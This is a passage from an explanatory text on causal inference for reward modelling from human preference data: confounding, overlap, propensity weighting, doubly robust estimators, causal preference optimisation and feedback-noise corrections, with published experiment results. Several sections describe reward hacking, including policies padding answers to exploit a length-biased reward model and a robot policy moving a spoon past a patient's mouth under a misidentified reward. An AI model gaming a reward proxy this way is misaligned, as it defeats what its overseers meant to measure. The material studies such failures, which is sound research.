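The first equality requires unconfoundedness, meaning that the people who saw these texts would choose as the whole population would. This fails in the drug example, because 78% is not 36%. The second requires consistency, meaning that the recorded choice L is the person's response to the texts on record. Both require positivity, since the conditional averages are undefined if nobody could have seen the texts.

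Consistency fails when a dataset records different treatments as the same one. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on causal inference with text, assumes no hidden versions of the treatment and no interference between units. If raters favour the right-hand side of the screen, the same answer shown on the left and on the right is two treatments, and a dataset that leaves out the side merges them. Interference would occur if one judgement influenced the next, which is partly why PRISM's interface hid the numerical scores from participants.

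Raw text cannot satisfy positivity in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. A sampler may give most of them some minute probability, so the condition can hold in theory, but any dataset will contain only a tiny fraction of them. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes a separate obstacle, which arises when an analyst studies one attribute, such as a formal tone, and adjusts for the text to remove confounding. Because the text determines the tone, the probability of a formal tone given the full text is 0 or 1, and the analyst cannot compare formal and informal cases with the same text.

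The way out is to work with features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that some function turns each prompt and answer into a list of latent features: Zˣ for properties of the prompt, such as its topic, and Zᵀ for properties of the answer, such as its correctness or length. *Latent sufficiency* says that these features contain everything that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* says that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. Given both, along with consistency and unconfoundedness,

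E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ]

so a new pair of answers can borrow its prediction from old pairs with the same features. If C is the rater's type or objective and it affects both prompts and choices, positivity has to hold within each group:

0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ | C = c) < 1

This is called latent overlap. The formula includes the prompt's features, even though both answers share the prompt, because the effect of an answer's features on the reward can depend on the task. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a story. If the reward were a prompt score plus an answer score, the prompt's features would cancel when the two answers are compared.

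Latent sufficiency is the most important assumption here and the hardest for a lab to check, because the developer has no ready-made list of features. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that nearly all causal inference from text depends on some latent representation, and that estimating the representation can itself create an identification problem or overfitting. They recommend discovering features in one part of the sample and estimating effects in the other. A representation that retains too much brings back the tone problem, but if it leaves out something that raters care about, the analysis will attribute the missing feature's effect to whatever accompanies it.

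Even a complete list of features would leave many combinations to compare. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of answer and more than a million ordered pairs, not counting types of prompt or rater. So training a reward model also requires assuming that the effects of features combine in some regular way.

Even if every assumption holds, comparisons identify only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. They can't show whether either answer is good, or whether the model handles one prompt better than another, so a lab that wants to know has to ask raters separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let raters declare both answers invalid, and PRISM asked for ratings on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ratings do contain information about how good each answer is, though people may use the same scale differently.

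The identified difference also depends on the mix of people sampled. In the drug example, the difference for the technical answer is −0.58 in a random sample of users, which is the log odds of 36%. It is +2.20 among experts and −0.85 among everyone else.

### When two features move together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran two experiments to see what happens as overlap shrinks. The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to determine the winner of each comparison. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, which differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the gap in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on only the text and the winner.

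Each model was tested on two datasets. The first had the same correlation as the model's training set. The second contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which produced a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, familiar distribution | Accuracy, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
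| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Familiar accuracy fell by 1.7 points and shifted accuracy by 6.7. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would hardly have noticed a problem. The gap between the columns is already 4.8 points when the correlation is zero, so some of it does not come from training. Pairs with a merit on each side are probably harder to judge. The correlation roughly doubles the gap, to 9.8 points.

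A shortage of informative comparisons explains this. If one answer is better on both qualities, it wins whatever their relative weights are, so the comparison doesn't help to estimate the weights. Only pairs in which each answer is better on one quality do. For normally distributed gaps with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% at zero correlation and 14% at 0.9, or about 7,500 and 2,200 of the 15,000 comparisons. Across the whole of UltraFeedback the correlation is 0.63, which would leave about 28%. Every combination of features was possible in these training sets, so the models could have recovered the right weights with unlimited data.

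A formula with two inputs determined the winners, and the shifted test is close to the worst case. Real raters respond to more features and with more noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the mechanism, but it can't reliably show how many points a production system would lose.

### When the rater's aim goes with the prompt

The second experiment, on confounding, used HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with two halves. Raters judged which answer was more helpful in one half and which was more harmless in the other, where the prompts often tried to elicit harmful behaviour. The objective raters were given therefore always matched the prompt type. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing cases, such as which answer to a prompt from the helpful half was more harmless. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could set the share of training examples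 in which the objective matched the prompt type anywhere from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data). Each training set had 30,000 examples.

They compared three reward models, all of which received the rater's objective along with the text. The base model simply took the objective as one more input. The multihead model first turned the text into a shared representation and then passed it to one of two output networks, one per objective. The adversarial model added a further network that tried to guess the objective from the shared representation. Its training loss was

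L_R − λ · L_adv

where L_R is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, L_adv is the guessing network's error, and λ was 1. The guesser learns to make its own error small, while the rest of the model learns to make that error large. The idea is to strip out information about the prompt type, for which the objective serves as a proxy, so that the model can't mistake it for a cause of the reward.

The real test is on mismatched examples, such as a harmlessness judgement on an ordinary request for assistance. Accuracy there was as follows.

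| Training examples where objective matches prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Under complete confounding, all three models score below 55%, not far above chance, and the adversarial model does slightly worse than the other two. On matched examples, it scored 68.4%, the best of the three. If the lab had chosen a model using a standard held-out test, it would have picked the one that did worst on the question it cared about.

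The causal designs help once the data contain some mismatched examples. The adversarial model beats the base model by 3.0 points at 90% and 4.6 points at 80%. But it also leads by 3.7 points at 50%, where the objective does not predict the prompt type and there is no confounding to remove. Much of the lead must therefore come from the separate output networks or from ordinary regularisation. The adversary's contribution is clearer from a comparison with the multihead model, which the adversarial model beats by 0.8 points without confounding and by 2.6 to 2.7 points at 80% and 90%.

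Changing the data improved accuracy more than changing the model did. Reducing the share of matched examples from 100% to 90%, which means 3,000 mismatched examples in 30,000, raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points. In the theory behind the adversary, prompt features can matter for the reward, but the adversary penalises the model for retaining some of them. Removing information about the prompt type could do harm where that type changes what people want.

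The models also had an advantage that most labs can't give theirs, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had assigned every rater's objective and therefore knew it. They acknowledge that real objectives usually remain unobserved. For example, a thumbs-up in a chat window doesn't show whether the user valued accuracy, safety or a friendly tone.

### How much raters differ

Confounding through the rater matters only if people's preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers were curated to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the two. Preferences varied widely within every country, and English answers from 21 language models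 to the same prompts matched only 41% of these preferences.

PRISM shows a similar pattern for whole models. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. These rankings reflect topic as well as taste, since people in different places asked about different things. If men ask more about aliens and a model answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike that model. Clusters of near-identical prompts provide stronger evidence. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that differences between people persisted even when their prompts were nearly the same.

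Yet in PRISM-X, participants rated a model that learned each person's tastes only 1.46 points out of 100 above one trained on everyone's pooled feedback. Perhaps most preferences are shared. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also suggest that a pooled model can infer preferences from the topic, because people who ask about the same topic tend to like similar answers. In that case, the link between person and prompt helped the model serve its own users, even though it confounds estimates of what people in general prefer. Work by Zhang, Milli and colleagues supports a third possible explanation, that PRISM's answers varied too little in the values they expressed for standard training methods to learn people's preferences about those values.

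### Assigning prompts at random

Assigning prompts to raters at random directly addresses confounding through the prompt. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, does this in part. Raters judged answers both to their own prompts and to prompts set in advance, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. *PERSONA* (2024), a testbed with simulated users, took its questions from PRISM but made the users' profiles independent of the topics. The stated reason was that a model might otherwise link a topic to the demographic group that raises it most and adopt that group's opinions.

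Random assignment makes the task artificial, because raters have to judge answers to questions they would never ask, on behalf of people they may not understand. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) suggests how hard this can be, based on a related task. It compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the emotions that outsiders saw in them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45. Random assignment also answers the cross-section question, which isn't always the one a product needs answered. A reasonable compromise is to let users write their own prompts and rate the answers, and also to send a random fraction of those prompts to other raters. The HH-RLHF results suggest that even 10% can be useful.

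A lab that skipped this step can look for the consequences by checking whether rater characteristics predict topics. In PRISM, 11% of the coefficients linking identity to topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel. The link was moderate, though, because 84% of the small neighbourhoods of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as expected under random sampling.

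### Varying responses independently

Sampling several answers from one model often yields the same answer in different words. For the everyday prompts in the five-country survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 15% of four-answer sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Raters can't show a preference for values that are missing from the answers they see. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. When a GPT-4o judge picked winners according to one chosen value, models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original models about half the time, while models fine-tuned on the varied answers did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge scored the results, so the experiment shows that the varied answers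 made a preference learnable, but it doesn't show that people hold that preference.

Asking for diverse answers widens coverage but changes several features at once. To isolate one feature's effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. A lab can use these pairs to estimate an average marginal component effect, which is how often people choose an answer that has the feature over one that lacks it, averaged over combinations of the other features. The pairs are difficult to produce because a complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, and a rewrite meant to change only the tone may also change the content. Raters also spend time on answers that the lab's own model would rarely write.

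Holding a feature fixed takes fewer resources, but we learn less from it. PRISM instructed its models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't confound the ratings. Extra characters still raised scores, and the models that Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained on these ratings wrote opening answers 71 characters longer than the other models. A cap reduces confounding by length within the dataset, but it provides no data on whether people would like a 300-word answer.

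Either a strong correlation between features across pairs, such as the 0.63 in UltraFeedback, or a combination of features that never appears in the data is a sign that the experimental design was neglected. A lab can check for both before it pays any raters.

### Recording who rated, and for what

If the lab doesn't know the rater's type or objective, it can't check overlap within groups or adjust for differences between them. Some of this information is easy to record. A lab that asks raters to judge harmlessness should store that instruction with every label. A stable rater identifier lets the lab compare one person's choices across prompts. Detailed profiles take more time and carry privacy risks. Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on PRISM's survey and conversations, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that privacy risks remain even with pseudonyms. Raters can also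 explain their choices, as they did for 44% of comparisons in Community Alignment, but this takes time and they may not give the real reason.

Raters can interpret the same stated objective differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently, so consistency checks won't reveal these differences.

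When a lab leaves this information out, differences between groups look like noise. Asking the same people the same questions twice helps to separate the two. If their answers stay the same but they disagree with one another, the lab is probably missing a rater variable. More information about the raters won't help much if people contradict their own earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same side in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", while chance would give 50%.

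Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The lab should at least check whether the raters it removes come mainly from one group.

### Randomising screen position

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell why. Raters might favour whatever they read last, or stronger models might have supplied the second response more often. Randomising the order would have separated these explanations. PRISM-X did randomise it, and the four positions received 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of first places, so the layout caused the excess for the last position.

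Randomising the order takes little more than a line of code and a column in the log. The lab can also show some pairs twice with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, did this for 10% of its comparisons and found that human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) randomised the sides and also excluded every rater with a significant preference for left or right, which discarded all their judgements.

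Position affects human raters so little that failing to randomise the order of the models seldom causes serious problems. Randomising matters much more if a lab replaces people with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the participants in PRISM-X and held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time.

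## Learning from feedback that nobody randomised

Randomised comparisons require paying raters, while a product in daily use produces clicks, copied answers, votes and star ratings at almost no extra cost. These signals contain information about preferences. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on people's ordinary interactions with chatbots, without annotated preference pairs. With 4 or 8 billion parameters, they matched or beat conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements greatly improved a reward model's predictions of which answer people preferred, though its paired data contained only 695 comparisons.

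Such feedback misleads in two main ways. Some of it is wrong, as when a user presses the wrong button or copies an answer to mock it. It also comes mostly from people who feel strongly. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 like it. If 10% of those who like it vote, and 30% of those who dislike it, the log will contain 70 votes for the answer and 90 against, so approval will appear to be 44% when it is really 70%.

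Every user in the chat company's log votes, and every vote is sincere, so the log has neither problem. Its only distortion is confounding by user type, which is the easiest of the three to correct if the company knows each user's type.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Let T be 1 if a user received a long answer and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the user approved. The propensity e(u) is the chance that a user of type u receives a long answer, which is 0.8 for enthusiasts and 0.2 for sceptics. Write Y(long) for the user's potential response to a long answer. If chance alone decides who receives a long answer within each type, then

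E[T·Y / e(u) | u] = e(u) · E[Y(long) | u] / e(u) = E[Y(long) | u]

Averaging over the types gives the approval rate the company would see if everyone received long answers. The estimate from n users is

(1/n) Σ Tᵢ·Yᵢ / e(uᵢ)

Enthusiasts approved 720 long answers, and each approval counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, which makes 900. Sceptics approved 100, and each counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, which makes 500. The weighted total is 1,400 approvals for 2,000 users, or 70%. The same calculation for short answers also gives 70%.

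Back-door adjustment gave the same figures, but it requires knowing how much each type of user likes long answers, while weighting requires only the probability that each type received one. Weighting can therefore have an advantage for a company whose own software chose the answers, since the company may be able to look those probabilities up.

If the company has to estimate the propensities, errors in them carry over to the result. A company that ignores user type and uses 0.5 for everyone gets 82% again. One that estimates the sceptics' propensity as 0.1 counts their 100 approvals as 1,000 and gets 95%.

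Propensities near zero make an estimate unreliable even when they are exactly right. Suppose the layout had shown long answers to only 2 of the 1,000 sceptics. Each of the two would then stand in for 500 people, so the estimate would be 45%, 70% or 95%, depending on whether neither, one or both of them approved. The average over many such logs would still be 70%, but the company has only one log. Capping the weights at 20 would narrow the range to 45–47%, but every estimate in that range is well below the correct 70%.

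### The doubly robust estimator

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with an outcome model, which predicts the approval rate g(u) of long answers among users of type u:

(1/n) Σ [ g(uᵢ) + Tᵢ·(Yᵢ − g(uᵢ)) / e(uᵢ) ]

The first term is the model's prediction for every user. The second term corrects this prediction using the model's errors on the users who received long answers.

Suppose the outcome model was fitted to the raw log and predicts 82% approval for everybody. For the 800 enthusiasts who received long answers, it predicts 656 approvals. They gave 720, which is 64 more, and weighting increases that difference to 80. For the 200 sceptics who received long answers, it predicts 164 approvals. They gave 100, which is 64 fewer, and weighting increases that shortfall to 320. The net correction is −240 approvals over 2,000 users, or −12 points, which lowers the estimate from 82%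 to 70%.

The rescue also works the other way round. If the outcome model correctly predicts 90% and 50%, its errors within each group add up to zero, so the estimate is 70% even with a propensity of 0.5 for everyone. With ê for the propensity the company uses and μ(u) for the true approval rate, the estimator's average error is

E[ (e(u)/ê(u) − 1) · (μ(u) − g(u)) ]

The bias is zero if either the prediction or the propensity is correct for every user type. If the company combines the 82% prediction with a propensity of 0.5, both are wrong and the estimate goes back to 82%. In practice the two models often fail together because they draw on the same records. A company that never recorded user type has no good way to get either of them right.

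### Causal preference optimisation

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, gave an early statement of how to train a language model with these estimators. Their data consist of single texts, each with one reader's numerical response. The goal is to find the language model f whose texts would get the best average response from random readers. If P_f(x) is the probability that f writes text x, P_R(x) is the probability that an experiment assigns x to a reader, and g(x) is the average response to x over all readers, that average is

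V(f) = Σ P_f(x)·g(x) = Σ P_R(x) · [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · g(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the experiment's own texts, so recorded responses can estimate it:

V_IPW(f) = (1/n) Σ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ

Causal preference optimisation (CPO) adjusts f to make this as large as possible. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model ĝ and m texts X̃ written by a fixed language model f₀:

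V_DR(f) = (1/n) Σ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [P_f(X̃ⱼ) / P_f₀(X̃ⱼ)] · ĝ(X̃ⱼ)

The second sum on its own is close to ordinary RLHF, with ĝ as the reward model. DR-CPO is appealing because it can train ĝ on a large confounded log and correct ĝ's errors with a smaller randomised dataset. Lin and colleagues also show that including ĝ reduces variance if m is large and ĝ predicts responses better than a constant would.

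So CPO still needs an experiment, and only the outcome model can use feedback that nobody randomised. DR-CPO works without any randomised data if the outcome model accounts for every confounder, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely know them all.

The weights are also far less stable for whole texts than for two answer lengths. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. If f gives every token of a 100-token text 5% more probability than P_R does, the ratio is about 130. If it gives every token 5% less, the ratio is about 0.006. If the log ratio per token varies independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2, a few texts dominate the estimate, and 10,000 texts of 100 tokens carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones.

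The overlap assumption is also hard to satisfy. If an experiment assigns texts at random from a fixed collection, P_R is zero for every text outside it, so a language model that writes anything new violates the assumption. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice. In their experiments, they replaced the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a language model fine-tuned on the collection. That model gives new texts some probability, but V_IPW is guaranteed to be unbiased only if P_R is known exactly.

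### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets, updating only a small set of added weights. They wanted the model to write less hateful text using the first dataset, which contains comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators marked as hate speech or not. They wanted it to write more persuasive text using the second, in which readers saw texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. Software had assembled each text from passages on two or three randomly chosen themes, such as bravery or mistreatment.

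The experiments compared CPO and DR-CPO with plain fine-tuning on the texts and with training on the outcome model alone. GPT-4 chose the better of two completions for each of 2,000 prompts.

| Comparison | Win rate, hate speech | Win rate, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against outcome model alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning | 52.4% | 47.7% |
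| DR-CPO against outcome model alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

The 95% intervals extend about 2.2 points on either side. DR-CPO did better than CPO on hate speech, although its lead is within the margin of error. On the Hong Kong data, CPO won all its comparisons, and DR-CPO did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong responses were too hard to predict. Language models predicted them so poorly that the study used a linear regression on word categories as the outcome model, and a weak outcome model can add more noise than it removes.

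To test robustness, they trained outcome models on the Hong Kong data with every response negated, so that 60 became −60. The randomised part of DR-CPO kept the true responses. When they trained on the outcome model alone, the version with correct data beat the version with negated data 54.6% of the time over 600 pairs, so negation did harm. For DR-CPO, the correct version won only 45.6% of the time, with an interval of 41.6% to 49.6%, so negating the outcome model's data had apparently improved the result.

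Double robustness implies little change here, and Lin and colleagues leave explaining the improvement to future work. One possible explanation lies in the signs in the formula. An outcome model trained on negated data predicts mostly negative numbers, so Y − ĝ is positive for nearly every text in the experiment. Training then raises the probability of all those texts and lowers that of the texts from f₀. This resembles plain fine-tuning, which had already beaten DR-CPO on this dataset. Negation is also a severe form of label corruption and doesn't reproduce a confounder such as user type.

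Using GPT-4 as the judge adds more doubt. Thirty people repeated 200 of the Hong Kong comparisons, about three per comparison. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.170, and their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.219. If both options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.17 means that two people agree about 58% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human annotators, and it may be, but the figures mostly show that people could hardly tell which text was better. GPT-4 also answered a different question from the original readers, who each read one text and then gave their own level of support.

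*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to pairs of responses. Its propensity is the probability that the reference policy, the model that wrote the training responses, produces a given text. The estimator converges to the right answer if either this policy or the preference model is correct. A lab that generated its own pairs can look up the probabilities, but many public datasets mix responses from several models. The method caps very large ratios to stabilise training, which reduces variance but adds bias, as does capping the sceptics' weights at 20.

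### Correcting clicks and votes

None of these methods deals with wrong votes or with people who don't vote. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both for clicks, copies and upvotes. (An unrelated method, also called CausalRM, tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features of a text.) Wang and Pan's training loss models how errors arise and weights each example by the inverse of its propensity, the chance that a user gives feedback on that response.

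A later paper with several of the same authors, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, sets out how such a noise correction works. Let μ be the chance that a user who likes an answer is recorded as disliking it, and ν the chance of the opposite error. If p is the true approval rate, the recorded rate is

(1 − μ − ν)·p + ν

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the enthusiasts' 90% shows up as 73% and the sceptics' 50% as 45%. Subtracting ν and dividing by 1 − μ − ν recovers the true rates. To train a reward model, one corrects the loss for each vote in the same way. If ℓ(1) is the loss when the true label is "like" and ℓ(0) the loss when it is "dislike", the corrected losses are

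recorded like: [(1 − ν)·ℓ(1) − μ·ℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

recorded dislike: [(1 − μ)·ℓ(0) − ν·ℓ(1)] / (1 − μ − ν)

Averaged over the errors, these equal the loss on the true labels. But we can't normally work out μ and ν from the log. A recorded approval rate of 45% could come from a true rate of 50% with these error rates, or from a true rate of 45% with no errors. Pan and colleagues therefore use a small set of clean labels to estimate error rates that vary from case to case. They also assume each response has one true label. In one of their examples, annotators who prefer sympathy to practical advice count as a source of noise, even though they may be reporting their own tastes accurately.

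The propensity weights have a similar limit. In the example with 70 votes for and 90 against, the right weights are 10 for each favourable vote and 3.33 for each unfavourable one, which recovers the 700 admirers and 300 critics. If the propensity depends only on the response, it is 16% for everyone who read this answer, so all 160 votes get the same weight and approval stays at 44%. Such weights can correct for differences in how much feedback each answer attracts, but not for critics of an answer voting more often than its admirers.

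Wang, Pan and colleagues tested reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, with mean absolute errors of 0.27, 0.225 and 0.119 respectively. They report that training with CausalRM improved safety results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These gains are large, but all three datasets contain explicit annotations rather than clicks from a live product. Tests on such data can show that a correction works when errors and missing votes follow an assumed pattern, but not whether real users follow that pattern.

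Copies are harder to use than votes because they include no negative signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a satisfied user may read an answer and leave. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a friendly chat. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. For each uncopied answer, it estimates the chance that the user disliked it and the chance that they liked it but didn't copy it.

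They simulated this behaviour on the same three annotated datasets and measured how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
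| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The standard causal estimators did worse than no correction in three of the six cases. They still treated uncopied answers as disliked, so they reweighted incorrect labels. ImplicitRM's advantage was larger when fewer satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the uncorrected model was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users acted and 0.10 when 90% did.

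Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated chances for uncopied answers are correct. A log of copies isn't enough to show that they are. If users copy 20% of some kind of answer, they might like 40% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like 80% and copy a quarter. Both cases produce the same log, and only extra assumptions or extra data can tell them apart.

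A small experiment can supply that data. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study products whose users choose their own model. A user who likes concise prose, for example, may pick a model known for it and then rate it generously. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a randomised experiment, together with software that reruns each model on stored prompts, is enough to recover how well each model would do if everyone used it. The experiment measures how people rate texts, and the reruns produce the texts that each model writes. The log of users' own choices and ratings isn't needed for this, and its only possible benefit is to reduce estimation error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods, including one that ignored the log, and none was best throughout.

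### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable offers a way round a confounder that nobody recorded. It must change the treatment, share no causes with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. With instrument Z, treatment D and outcome Y, the simplest estimate of the effect is

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

Suppose the chat company has no record of user type but can change a default setting for a random half of its users. The change raises the share of long answers from 80% to 90% among enthusiasts and from 20% to 30% among sceptics. Approval is 70% in both halves. The setting raised the share of long answers by 10 points and changed approval by 0, so the estimated effect of length on approval is 0/10 = 0, which is correct.

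This estimate is less precise than one from assigning long and short answers directly. With 1,000 users in each half, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 2 points, and dividing by 0.1 raises that to about 20 points. The company would need about 200,000 users to match the precision of direct assignment with 2,000. If the effect of length varies between people, the estimate also applies only to those whose answers the setting changed.

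In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes using instrumental variables to remedy reward hacking, where a model earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The instrument would be a randomly assigned response template that constrains format independently of content. Fokoué argues that this would separate the effect of response quality on human preference from that of surface features.

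This instrument does not meet the conditions for validity. If a template changes only format and not content, it doesn't change quality, so Cov(Z, D) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The change in format can also sway raters directly, but a valid instrument for quality must affect ratings only through quality. The formula also needs Y to be the true preference, which nobody observes. Using ratings instead would bring any rater biases into the estimate.

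A more basic problem is that instruments remove confounding, but when a rater rewards an answer for its bullet points, the bullet points really do cause the higher rating. An ideal experiment would find the same effect. Random templates are still useful as an ordinary randomised experiment that measures how much format alone changes ratings. A developer could then decide how much of that effect to keep in the reward.

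Better instruments exist for other questions. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the model affects ratings only through its text, which is plausible for single answers when a product assigns models at random and hides their names. Random assignment is then a valid instrument for the whole text, but not for length, because models also differ in many other ways. If users want to choose their own model, the company can randomise the default.

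Another candidate is a randomised request for feedback, which changes who votes without changing the answer they saw. Suppose the company asks a random 5% of readers to rate the answer before they continue, nearly all of them do, and about 70% like it. Among the other readers, 7% vote favourably and 9% unfavourably, so about 10% of those who like the answer vote, compared with about 30% of those who dislike it. The company could not get these propensities from the log, and it can use them to reweight votes on similar answers. The figures will be wrong if people press any button just to get past the question, so the company should first check whether they give the same rating when asked again.

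## Training a reward model to ignore irrelevant features

Careful collection of feedback lowers the risk that a reward model learns to reward the wrong thing, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its quality plus 0.3 for every hundred words. Answer A has quality 1.0 and 100 words, and answer B has quality 0.6 and 400 words. The model scores them 1.3 and 1.8, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that B wins with probability 0.62. On quality alone, A would win with probability 0.60. During policy training, adding 400 words of padding to an answer would raise its score by 1.2, three times the difference in quality between A and B.

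An ordinary accuracy test can miss this. If the longer answers in a dataset are usually better, a model that rewards length will still pick the better answer most of the time. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a policy can behave badly even when the reward model it was trained on scores well for accuracy. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between runs of a simulated robot, using a known reward formula to decide which run was better. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the known formula.

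| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed behaviour than for that of the policy trained on the true formula, so the failure came from the reward rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the absolute distance did. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that is correlated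 with the cause of the preferences but is not itself the cause.

When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, the policies improved drastically. Throughout, the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted policy quality poorly, and policies trained with more accurate reward models were sometimes worse. A robot's state is a list of named numbers, so a developer can delete the irrelevant ones. An answer's length can't be removed in the same way, so language model researchers have tried to make the reward model ignore it.

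### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this goal a formal definition. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let T be the prompt and response together. T(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with everything that doesn't depend on Z left as it was. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

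r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

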